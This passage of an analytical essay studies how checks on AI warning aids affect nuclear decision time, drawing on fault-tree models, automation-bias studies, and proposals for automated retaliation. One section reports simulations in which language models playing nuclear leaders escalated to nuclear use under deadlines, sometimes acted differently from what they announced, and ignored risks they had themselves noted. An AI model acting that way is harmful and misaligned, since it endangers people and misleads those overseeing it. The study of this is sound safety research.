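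Now add a check that interrupts this work for r minutes and catches a share c of the false alarms. (Here c is a share rather than a number of minutes.) The officers have D − r minutes left for their usual work, so the chance that a false alarm gets past both is (1 − c) × e^(−(D − r)/τ). The check lowers the risk only if

c > 1 − e^(−r/τ)

If τ is two minutes, a one-minute check must catch more than 39 percent of false alarms to reduce the share that outlast the deadline, and a two-minute check must catch more than 63 percent. In the six-minute example, a one-minute check that catches half of false alarms lowers that share from 5.0 percent to 4.1 percent. One that catches only 30 percent raises it to 5.7 percent, leaving the leader less safe than with no check.

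The final condition does not include the decision time, so a leader with 20 minutes needs just as good a check as a leader with six, as long as the check fits into the time available. The leader with 20 minutes has much less to lose from a bad check, though, because without any check only about one false alarm in 22,000 would last past the deadline.

| Average time to resolve a false alarm (τ) | Ten-second check must catch | One-minute check must catch | Two-minute check must catch |
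|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 8% | 39% | 63% |
| 3.5 minutes | 5% | 25% | 44% |
| 6 minutes | 3% | 15% | 28% |

The table implies that a check worth doing without AI may not be worth doing once an AI aid speeds up officers' work. If the aid helps officers resolve alarms in two minutes instead of three and a half, each minute of their work becomes more valuable, so a one-minute check has to catch 39 percent of false alarms instead of 25 to be worth doing. The aid is still a large improvement, because with six minutes to decide, it would reduce the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from 18 percent to 5.

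The assumption of a constant chance per minute is probably the weakest. Officers find the cause of some alarms at once, while others might puzzle them for an hour. Suppose 90 percent of false alarms take one minute on average and the rest take ten, so that the overall average is still about two minutes. After five minutes, nearly all the remaining alarms are hard ones, which another minute of ordinary work is unlikely to resolve. With a six-minute deadline, a one-minute check then needs to catch only 14 percent of false alarms instead of 39 percent.

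However, the check would have to catch 14 percent of the hard false alarms too. The formula assumes that a check is equally likely to catch every false alarm, but it might mostly catch those the officers were about to resolve anyway. A check that caught 80 percent of the easy alarms and none of the hard ones would be nearly useless. The best check would look for something the officers' usual work tends to miss, such as a fault in the AI aid.

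A check doesn't delay the officers if a second analyst does it while they keep working. In that case r is zero, and catching even one false alarm in a hundred lowers the risk. Adding an analyst to each shift may therefore reduce risk more than improving a check that interrupts everyone.

### Real attacks that a check dismisses

So far the calculation has counted only false alarms, but a check can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. In the first illustration, the sensor raised 10,000 false alarms and reported 99 attacks. If the false alarms lasted two minutes on average and officers had six minutes to decide, about 498 would outlast the deadline. A one-minute check that caught half of the false alarms would reduce that number to about 410. If the check also led officers to dismiss 2 percent of the reported attacks, they would miss about two more attacks.

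Whether it is worth missing two additional attacks to avoid 88 unresolved false alarms depends on how often leaders would launch on an unresolved alarm. If they always launched, the check would prevent 88 mistaken launches, or 44 for each additional attack missed, which is clearly worthwhile. If they launched on only one in a hundred, it would prevent fewer than one mistaken launch while still missing the two attacks. Missing an attack also does less harm if submarines can still retaliate afterwards.

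Marsh argues that the chance of a false alarm cannot fall without the chance of a missed attack rising, and vice versa. This is true if officers have a fixed set of evidence and decide only how much of it to require. New evidence can reduce both kinds of error. For example, a radar could detect a missile that a satellite had missed, and it could also show that a satellite warning was false.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models a similar choice for an intelligence analyst who sees signs of a coming attack. In each period, the analyst estimates the likelihood of each stage of the crisis, projects how the crisis may develop, and either issues an alert or waits for more information. Waiting may prevent a false alert, but the response needs a minimum lead time. In the model, an alert that comes too late to provide that time results in the same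 loss as no alert.

The value of waiting therefore depends on what the analyst is likely to learn before that time runs out. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to the weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Japanese fleet had stopped transmitting by radio, and they argue that this silence was informative but analysts misinterpreted it. More time would not have helped an analyst who misread the evidence already available.

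Their model also allows for several kinds of alert, each with its own cost and lead time. This matters for output checks because a commander can take low-cost precautions before a check is finished. Suppose that starting the bombers' engines costs one unit and that doing it in time saves 200 units if the attack is real. Starting them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.5 percent. A single alarm in the first illustration puts that chance at 1 percent, which is high enough to justify starting the engines, though launching missiles on it would be absurd.

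### A model of accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues combined alarm rates, resolution times and decision times to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could lead to it. Engineers use the same method for nuclear power plants. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that have to coincide and adds the rates of failures that would each be enough on their own.

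In their model, the sequence can start with an ordinary false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, an alarm from a single sensor that officers fail to resolve before the deadline, or a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. The unresolved single-sensor alarm counts as serious only during a crisis. In each case, a launch follows only if the staff refer the alarm to the national leader and the leader decides to launch.

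| Input | Range | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a given year | 0–6% | 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | None chosen |
| Alarms from one sensor, per country per year | 43–255 | None chosen |
| Average time to resolve such an alarm | 1–6 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| US decision time in a crisis, land-based missiles | 15–25.5 minutes | 20.25 minutes |
| US decision time in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0–5.5 minutes | 3.25 minutes |
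| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | 0–100% | None chosen |

The alarm rates are NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which the model also applies to Russia. The most likely value for the chance of a crisis comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. Barrett and colleagues had no case of a leader deciding whether to launch on a false alarm during a crisis, so they treated every probability from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, giving an average of 50 percent.

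Under the model's most likely values, the type of missile strongly affects how many alarms can be resolved in time. In a three-week crisis, a country with an average alarm rate would have about eight alarms from a single sensor. If they all seemed to come from land-based missiles, the country would have 20.25 minutes to decide and would take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve each alarm. Only 0.3 percent of alarms would outlast the deadline, so almost certainly none of the eight would. If they seemed to come from submarines, about 40 percent would outlast it, or about three of the eight. A two-minute check that caught no errors would raise that share to 70 percent. For Russia, the model's most likely decision time against a submarine attack is effectively zero, which leaves no time for a check.

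Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, choosing each input at random from its range. The estimated chance of a launch on a false alarm averaged 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 percent and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

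A chance of 2 percent a year is consistent with the fact that no such war has ever happened. At that rate, the two countries would have had a 47 percent chance of avoiding one throughout the 37 years the model covers, from 1975 to 2012. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the absence of a war is grounds for rejecting only estimates above 8 percent a year.

The paper acknowledges that the lack of cases probably inflates its results. If leaders in a crisis would launch on one false alarm in 20 instead of one in two, the risk from false alarms then would be a tenth as large. For calmer periods, the estimate relies on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which the paper treats as a time when a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin did. However, the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong, which would tend to make its results too low.

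The median estimate from Barrett and colleagues' model is about 175 times Marsh's estimate for two overlapping false alarms. The main reason is that Marsh requires two sensors to fail independently at the same time, while Barrett and colleagues let staff refer an alarm to the leader without two such failures. No American alarm is known to have reached the leader, so they estimated the chance of this from the number that had not. A lower past alarm rate therefore raises the estimated chance that the next alarm reaches the leader, because there are fewer harmless alarms to learn from. This partly offsets the benefit of having fewer alarms, but the offset reflects the shortage of data more than how an AI aid that prevented false alarms would affect the risk.

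Decision time was among the inputs that most affected the results. Barrett and colleagues examined two ways to reduce the risk. One adds decision time directly by having each country keep its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other, which Podvig had suggested, is to take missiles off alert part of the time without revealing when.

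| Median chance of launch on a false alarm, per year | If it could happen at any time | If it could happen only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

With the most likely values, moving the Russian submarines would give a President 17 more minutes to decide in a crisis, far more than any output check discussed here would take. But the President would have to believe that they had moved. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country might promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a surprise attack, and that verifying their positions would need new methods. Taking missiles off alert has a similar weakness, because a country that learned to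 detect when the other's missiles were off alert could strike then.

The results cover only false alarms, which are one route to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, distinguishes 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and conventional wars that escalate. A check that prevented every false alarm would not affect most of these scenarios.

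### How many errors people catch

According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Brown advised President Carter after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The quantity c measures how good those safeguards are, and there is very little data on it.

The six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983 provide some evidence. Marsh writes that each time, the sensor site had no launch on its display, so a call to the site exposed the error. Six catches out of six are statistically compatible with a true catch rate as low as 61 percent. That rate is high enough to justify a one-minute check when alarms take two minutes to resolve, but not quite high enough to justify a two-minute check. Marsh's description also cannot be right for all six, because the March 1980 conference followed a real Soviet missile launch. Without that conference,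 the record is five out of five, and the lower limit falls to 55 percent.

None of those officers was checking the output of a machine-learning system. To catch an AI aid's error, they would need evidence that reveals it, and they would have to trust that evidence more than the aid's report. Suppose 80 percent of the aid's errors would be obvious on the radar operator's screen, but officers accept the aid's report without looking 40 percent of the time. They would catch 48 percent of its errors. A better radar display could raise this to 60 percent at most, while persuading officers to look every time would raise it to 80 percent.

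How often people accept such a report depends partly on what they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those who knew the most. An officer who has taken a short course on a new aid might therefore be more likely to accept its errors than one with no training.

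The participants' behavior also depended on how difficult the task was and on whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent or well tested. This could be a problem for fielding reviews, because telling officers that an aid has passed a year of tests may make them less willing to question it, even though an error in real use is likely to be one the testers did not anticipate. The experiment does not provide a value for c, because its participants were members of the public, whereas warning officers have training, colleagues on the telephone and far more at stake.

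A command could measure c for its own officers by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many they catch. Seven errors could be enough. If officers caught all seven, the command could be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 63 percent, which would justify a two-minute check in the earlier example. The result would apply only to errors like those in the exercise, and to officers who probably knew that it was an exercise. The command would also have to keep the test data off the live warning system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

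### Deadlines in simulated crises

An AI aid that recommends a response can make a different kind of error, giving reckless advice even when its picture of the attack is accurate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (AI systems that produce text) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis and studied their decisions.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the software occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one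 to simulate an accident.

Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious, lost every game against the other models, and used nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself. With a deadline, it used them in all eight of its games and won six. On Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

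In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then, as the deadline approached, chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as controlled and strictly limited. The accident rule turned this into all-out war. The same rule caused the only other all-out war that GPT-5.2 started. (Payne writes in some of his notes that the model chose all-out war itself, but his main text and the scores he reports for its choices contradict this.) Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

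If the games were independent, a difference as large as one in six against eight in eight would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The bigger problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to a government's survival, which might have made the model more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and story, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model otherwise behaved consistently across scenarios. He could test this by running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

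The deadlines also differ from the one a President would face in a missile alarm, because they limited the number of turns in the game rather than the time to think. GPT-5.2 could reason as carefully on the last turn as on the first. It may have escalated because it was about to lose and would face no consequences after the last turn. The games therefore don't show that a model makes worse decisions when it has less time to check them.

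The games suggest that having a model check its own reasoning may not help much. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear attack. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. GPT-5.2 then attacked. Both models had identified the danger, so a self-check that counted only the errors they noticed would have produced a high c, even though noticing them did not change what the models did.

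These games don't show how human leaders behave, because the models had no cities to lose and no advisers to argue with, and Payne had given the fictional leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, whereas Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba after less than a week of open confrontation. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. More games would give a better estimate of how these three models behave, but would not reduce their differences from human leaders.

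Anyone reviewing an AI aid, though, needs to know how models behave. Payne concludes that testers should vary a scenario's time frame as well as its content, since a model that seems restrained without a deadline may be dangerous with one. A tester who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would probably have judged it the safest of the three.

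## How review can shorten the time to respond

A two-minute check of an AI system's output can leave a leader two minutes less to decide, and a two-year review before a system is fielded can leave officers with slower tools when an alarm comes. Either kind of review might also worry a government enough that it adopts plans that leave everyone less time to respond. These three arguments need different evidence, and one can be right even if the others are wrong.

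### Minutes taken from the leader

The simplest argument is a subtraction.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The leader must give an order by a fixed deadline. | The deadline depends on the forces and on what the order is for. |
| 2. Officers finish the check before they call the leader. | They could call the leader while the check is under way. |
| 3. Without the check, the assessment would be ready sooner. | The officers may be waiting for a radar report anyway. |
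| 4. The leader would act on an unchecked assessment. | A leader who would not trust it gains nothing by getting it early. |

If all four premises are true, each minute of checking leaves the leader a minute less to decide.

Nobody can change the deadline during an alarm, so a duty officer should treat it as fixed. A defense secretary should treat it as changeable, because a government can move it over ten years by buying different forces.

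Officers can run the check while they call and brief the President. In the long-range example, the call and briefing take three minutes. If officers start a two-minute check as they place the call, they finish before the briefing ends, and the President loses no time. In the submarine example, where the briefing takes two minutes, the check still fits with no time to spare.

The drawback is that the President gets calls about alarms that a check would have dismissed. In the eighteen months to June 1980, four alarms reached the second level of conference. If officers had called Carter at the start of each one, he would have heard four times that missiles might be on the way when no attack was happening. The officers could have told him that they were still checking, but he might have found it hard to wait.

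Whether a check saves time also depends on what it replaces. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping a human in the loop has historically meant that people verify and analyze what the warning systems report, deal with technical problems and make the launch decisions. If officers used to spend three minutes verifying a report and now spend two checking an AI's version of it, the leader has one more minute than before, though two fewer than if nobody checked the AI's version.

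Subtracting review time from the leader's time to respond works best when a nearby submarine attacks forces that the leader must use or lose, and officers won't call the leader until they have finished checking, but most alarms are not like that.

### Years spent with slower tools

Another argument concerns the months or years before an aid enters service.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A fielding review keeps an AI aid out of service. | Old computers, budgets and other priorities may be delaying it too. |
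| 2. The aid would save minutes compared with current tools. | Its supporters have not tested this against other ways of gaining time. |
| 3. Rivals are meanwhile fielding faster weapons and aids. | Some of the weapons arrive no sooner, and a rival's warning aid takes no time from anyone else. |
| 4. A serious alarm may come before the review ends. | In any one year it probably won't. |

The conclusion is that the leader will have less time in that alarm than if the government had skipped the review.

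*America Needs a Dead Hand* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) is the best-known account of the threat from faster weapons. Lowther and McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force officers, called the problem "attack-time compression." Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

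A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometers in six minutes. A ballistic missile would take about as long to travel that far, so the six-minute figure depends more on how close the launcher gets to the target than on the new engine. Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing when they say that low, maneuvering missiles are hard to detect and track.

It is less clear that AI would restore the lost minutes. Lowther and McGiffin want more AI in NC3 than almost anyone, yet they write that it may ease the problem only "to a small degree" by helping people detect an attack and choose among planned responses. They think the shortage of time would still be a fundamental problem, with the President having at most six minutes to decide.

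The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 specialists in nuclear and AI policy in February 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), concludes that the assumed benefits of AI for decision time and stability "remain untested against alternative approaches" that might work as well with less risk. AI may save time, but nobody has tested whether, say, a better conference line would save more. Some participants also worried that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time.

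A timed trial could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same recorded alarms and simulated attacks to crews with the AI aid, crews without it and crews with some simpler improvement. They would measure how long each crew took to produce an assessment it was willing to give the President, including the time spent reading and checking the AI's output. The Space Force's trial of its filter for false missile tracks counted the tracks removed, which is useful but provides little evidence of how much time, if any, the filter saved.

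Even if an aid would save time, something other than the review may be keeping it out of service. According to the Federation of American Scientists, much of the American NC3 system is too old to run AI in operations, and participants with government experience said that people who work on NC3 are unwilling to take risks with it. Scharre and Depp judged in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority for the Pentagon. Suppose the computers that would run an aid arrive in 2030 and its review takes two years. Starting the review in 2028 would avoid any delay, but if officials wait for the computers, the review will delay the aid until 2032.

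A standing review process could keep a state permanently behind, but only by a limited amount. If aids improve by ten seconds a year and each spends two years in review, the leader is always 20 seconds behind what is technically possible. The lag would reach a full minute only if aids improved by 30 seconds every year. At that rate, they would eliminate all three minutes of assessment in the long-range example within six years, leaving nothing more to gain.

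### When a government tries to make up the time

The argument with the largest possible cost is about how governments would react.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A review makes a government fear that it will respond too late. | New missiles and vulnerable forces are likelier causes of that fear. |
| 2. The government compensates by raising alert levels, pre-delegating authority, automating retaliation or planning to strike first. | It could protect its forces instead, or drop the check. |
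| 3. Its rival does the same. | The rival may not find out, or may have reasons to hold back. |
| 4. These measures cost more time than the review did. | Some of them give leaders more time. |

If the premises hold, a two-minute check could cost both governments far more than two minutes.

Governments have taken some of these measures. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise.

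Neither case involved a slow review of software. The Soviets used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the program's bias contributed to the scare. A reviewer who asked where the data came from might have prevented some of the compensation that this argument blames on review.

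### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how a small chance of attack might grow because each side fears what the other fears. He asked whether this could trap two rational players even if both understood what was happening. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

A small game with invented numbers shows how the trap could work. Countries A and B can each wait or strike, and neither can respond effectively once the other has struck. In each pair of numbers, A's result comes first.

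| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **A strikes** | −10, −100 | −80, −80 |

Both countries do best if both wait. But suppose A thinks there is a chance p that B will strike. On average, waiting gives A −100p, and striking gives it −10(1 − p) − 80p. Striking is better if p is more than one third. So a government that wants no war would still strike if it thought its rival was 40 percent likely to strike.

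Now suppose that each country can launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. If either strikes first, both get −80, the same as if both had struck. A's average result is −80p if it waits and −80 if it strikes, so waiting is better unless B is certain to attack.

A check that made both countries respond too late would therefore lower the threshold at which attacking makes sense from certainty to one third. If the check made them too late only half the time, the threshold would be about 82 percent. If they could still respond in time after the check, the threshold would not change.

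Fear of attack could start much lower and still reach one third, the point at which striking becomes the better choice. Suppose each government begins with a 5 percent chance of attacking, and each percentage point of risk it sees in its rival adds 0.8 of a point to its own chance. A's chance rises from 5 to 9 percent in response to B's 5, B's rises in the same way, and both keep rising until they reach 25 percent. If each point adds 0.9 instead, both reach 50 percent, well above one third.

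But two rational governments that knew all the numbers in the game would not behave like this. A 5 percent risk is far below the one-third threshold, so each would wait and expect the other to wait. Their fear would grow only if something actually made an attack more likely.

A warning system can shorten the time to respond because of the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Schelling's examples of these errors in *The Strategy of Conflict* are mistaking an attacking plane for a seagull and mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that fears missing an attack may accept weaker evidence of one. It is then more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to fear it more. Skipping a check can start this process as easily as requiring one.

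### The proposal for an automated American response

Lowther and McGiffin's article shows what compensation might look like in practice. Before coming to AI, they consider three other ways to deal with the shortage of time:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide on its response afterwards. It would have to accept many American deaths in the first strike.
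- It could improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and attack first when an attack seemed imminent. They describe this policy as "kill or be killed" and as contrary to American values.
- It could place cruise missiles near its rivals' borders or coasts, so that the rivals had as little time as the United States, in the hope that they would then negotiate.

Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is an AI system with "predetermined response decisions." The President would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. Lowther and McGiffin say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, not which option the country picks.

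The list supports the idea that people who fear responding too late will consider striking first, threatening rivals from closer range, and automating the response. But it is only the view of two analysts, who blame the shortage of time on Russian and Chinese weapons, not on the testing of American software.

Most of the response was critical. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reports harsh criticism from Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, who objected partly because taking people out of the loop might lead to an accidental launch. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) wrote that he and McGiffin had perhaps been naive not to expect such a reaction, and that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers. Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks (2024), based on the Petrov case,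 that AI often lacks the understanding of context that people use to recognize a false alarm.

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, with more detail on safeguards. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the President the response he had chosen in advance for a similar attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. The President could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would do each job, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

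Having people review a warning only when the algorithms disagree would catch an error that only one of the algorithms made, but not bad data that reached all of them, like the simulated attack in NORAD's computer in November 1979. In that case the algorithms would have agreed, so no one would have reviewed the warning.

By deciding in advance, a President could spend days on a choice that he would have only minutes to make after an alarm. However, he would be choosing without knowing what crisis he would face. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy favored bombing, and it would have been dangerous to store that preference in a machine.

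In the submarine example, detection takes one minute and launching takes three, so an automated system that skipped everything else could launch six minutes before impact. Designers might offer to use the spare time to let the President cancel. He would still need two minutes of assessment and two of briefing before he could judge whether to cancel, and the launch would still have to begin three minutes before impact. He would therefore have two minutes to decide, the same as he has to order a launch without automation. The important difference is that if nobody could reach him, the automatic system would launch, whereas under present rules there would be no launch.

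### What is known of Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of *Out of the Loop*, describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

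The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes three officers in the bunker who were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Lowther and McGiffin's accounts leave out the officers and make the system sound more automatic. They also quote Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, as saying that the system has been improved and still works.

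Perimeter is a poor example of automation that leaves leaders less time. A false report from a satellite could not have set it off, because it required both an explosion and a lost communications link. A Soviet leader who feared being killed before he could respond could activate Perimeter and wait to see whether the attack was real, instead of launching on warning. Lowther and McGiffin agree that Perimeter seems to have been meant partly to let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike.

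The proposed American system would respond to incoming weapons, before any explosion. It would automate retaliation, as Perimeter did, but Perimeter gave the leader more time to decide, while the American system in automatic mode would leave no decision to make. Perimeter was also dangerous, because the officers in the bunker might have had to decide the fate of several countries with no one to call.

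### Which governments would be tempted

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that governments that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike are the most willing to accept risky automation. Perimeter fits this, since the Soviets feared an attack on their leadership. The United States has less reason to accept that risk because it has submarines at sea. Horowitz and his coauthors also suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. It might do that even if it had plenty of time to respond to an attack.

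They mostly write about older, rule-based software. They considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations without human control, partly because an enemy could fool it with false data. They also expect that well-designed automation could give leaders more time. Their argument implies that a review does the most harm when it delays good automation in a country with vulnerable forces. That country would also be the most likely to rush bad automation into service.

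War games provide some evidence of the temptation. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a game run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players had reason to fear losing command of their nuclear forces. Some gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players who feared a total breakdown wanted to automate launch completely. They rarely explained how, and the game was short and stressful by design. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Schneider and two colleagues also found that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

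These players were reacting to the possible loss of their whole command system. A two-minute check is a much smaller threat, so it would probably provoke a much weaker reaction.

### Automated threats in survey experiments

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this would work by asking British citizens and members of Parliament about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Russian officials keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on.

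They ran three studies:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public first read a vaguer Russian warning. About half then read the human-controlled nuclear threat and half the automated one.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 people took a similar survey. The researchers removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike.
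- In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions, in random order.

In the first study, people who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled version. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed attacking, compared with 10.9 percent of the human-controlled group. They also rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. In the second study, automation again made the threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

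The MPs showed nearly the opposite pattern. They found the two threats equally believable, with an average estimate of about 39 percent for each. Yet support for attacking was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a gap that large would arise about one time in fifty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

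Making the threat explicit had clearer effects than automating it. In the first study, 35 percent of the public thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects of automation meaningful but modest.

The experiments do not measure decision time, but they weaken the case that slow review leads governments to automate. A government that can gain something in a crisis by automating its threats has a reason to do so however much time it has to respond, and faster reviews would not remove that reason. The studies also give little support to the idea that a rival would respond by automating its own weapons. In the first study, the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending compared with the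 human-controlled threat. However, concern about Russia was already so high that it had little room to rise, and participants were not asked whether Britain should automate its own weapons.

A rival may also react to automation that does not exist. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that governments could bluff about having such a system and that outsiders could hardly verify it. The Federation of American Scientists reports a similar worry, that states will assume their adversaries have connected automatic launch to early warning. A government might calm that fear by publicly requiring human checks, if its rivals believed it.

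Schwartz and Horowitz say the surest way to reduce the temptation is to have forces that can survive a first strike. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, thought such forces would also reduce the danger of false alarms. But new submarines take years to build, while a commander can tell officers to stop checking an AI's output with one order. Dropping the check is therefore the easiest way for a government to compensate if it suddenly fears it will respond too late. The leader would regain the two minutes but lose the check in a crisis, when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm.

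## How review can lengthen the time to respond

If a check shows that an alarm is false, the leader no longer has to decide how to respond. A standing rule against launching on an AI's warning alone can gain even more time, because the government can wait until after impact, as long as it will still have forces to retaliate with. A rival that believes the government will follow this rule may also feel less need to hurry.

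### Ending the countdown

The case for checking an AI's output during an alarm has three premises:

1. Nearly all alarms are false.
2. A check can show that a particular alarm is false.
3. Once officers know this, the leader no longer has a deadline.

If all three are true, a two-minute check usually does no significant harm, because in most cases no attack is coming.

Few people would dispute the first premise in peacetime, because real attacks are so rare, but it is weaker in a crisis. Whether a check can expose a false alarm depends on what information the officers can see. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at a missile-warning base in 2028. With his old equipment, he could compare an alert with the raw sensor data, but the new machine-learning tools report an incoming missile without showing him the data. He suspects a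 mistake but has no way to check for one, and he has less than two minutes to assess the warning and report it.

The third premise fails if the check takes longer than the leader has to decide. Suppose a call to a radar site takes three minutes and would show that the alarm is false. Against the long-range missile in the earlier examples, the leader has 15 minutes to decide, so the call would reveal the false alarm with 12 minutes to spare. Against the submarine missile, the leader has two minutes, so they have to guess before the call ends, with no more evidence than at the start. They would learn that there was no attack one minute after the deadline, which is too late if they have already launched.

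Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, describes four possible outcomes of an alarm. It is a close call if the President does not launch on a false alarm, and the system has worked as intended if the President launches in response to a real attack. The two disasters are launching on a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack. A check that finishes in time can prevent a mistaken launch, but if the President is still waiting for the result when real missiles land, there may be nobody left to order retaliation. Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander who has watched many exercises, thinks a President would very likely be uncertain in those minutes.

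Adding checks can create new risks. Ford summarizes Sagan's argument that some organizations are bound to have accidents, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to improvise. Extra safeguards make such an organization more complicated, which can hide errors or let one fault disable several safeguards at once. Sagan thinks American nuclear command became more like this after the Cuban missile crisis, as better sensors and computers made launch on warning possible. If he is right, a government would do better to give its officers more time than to add another check to a tight timetable.

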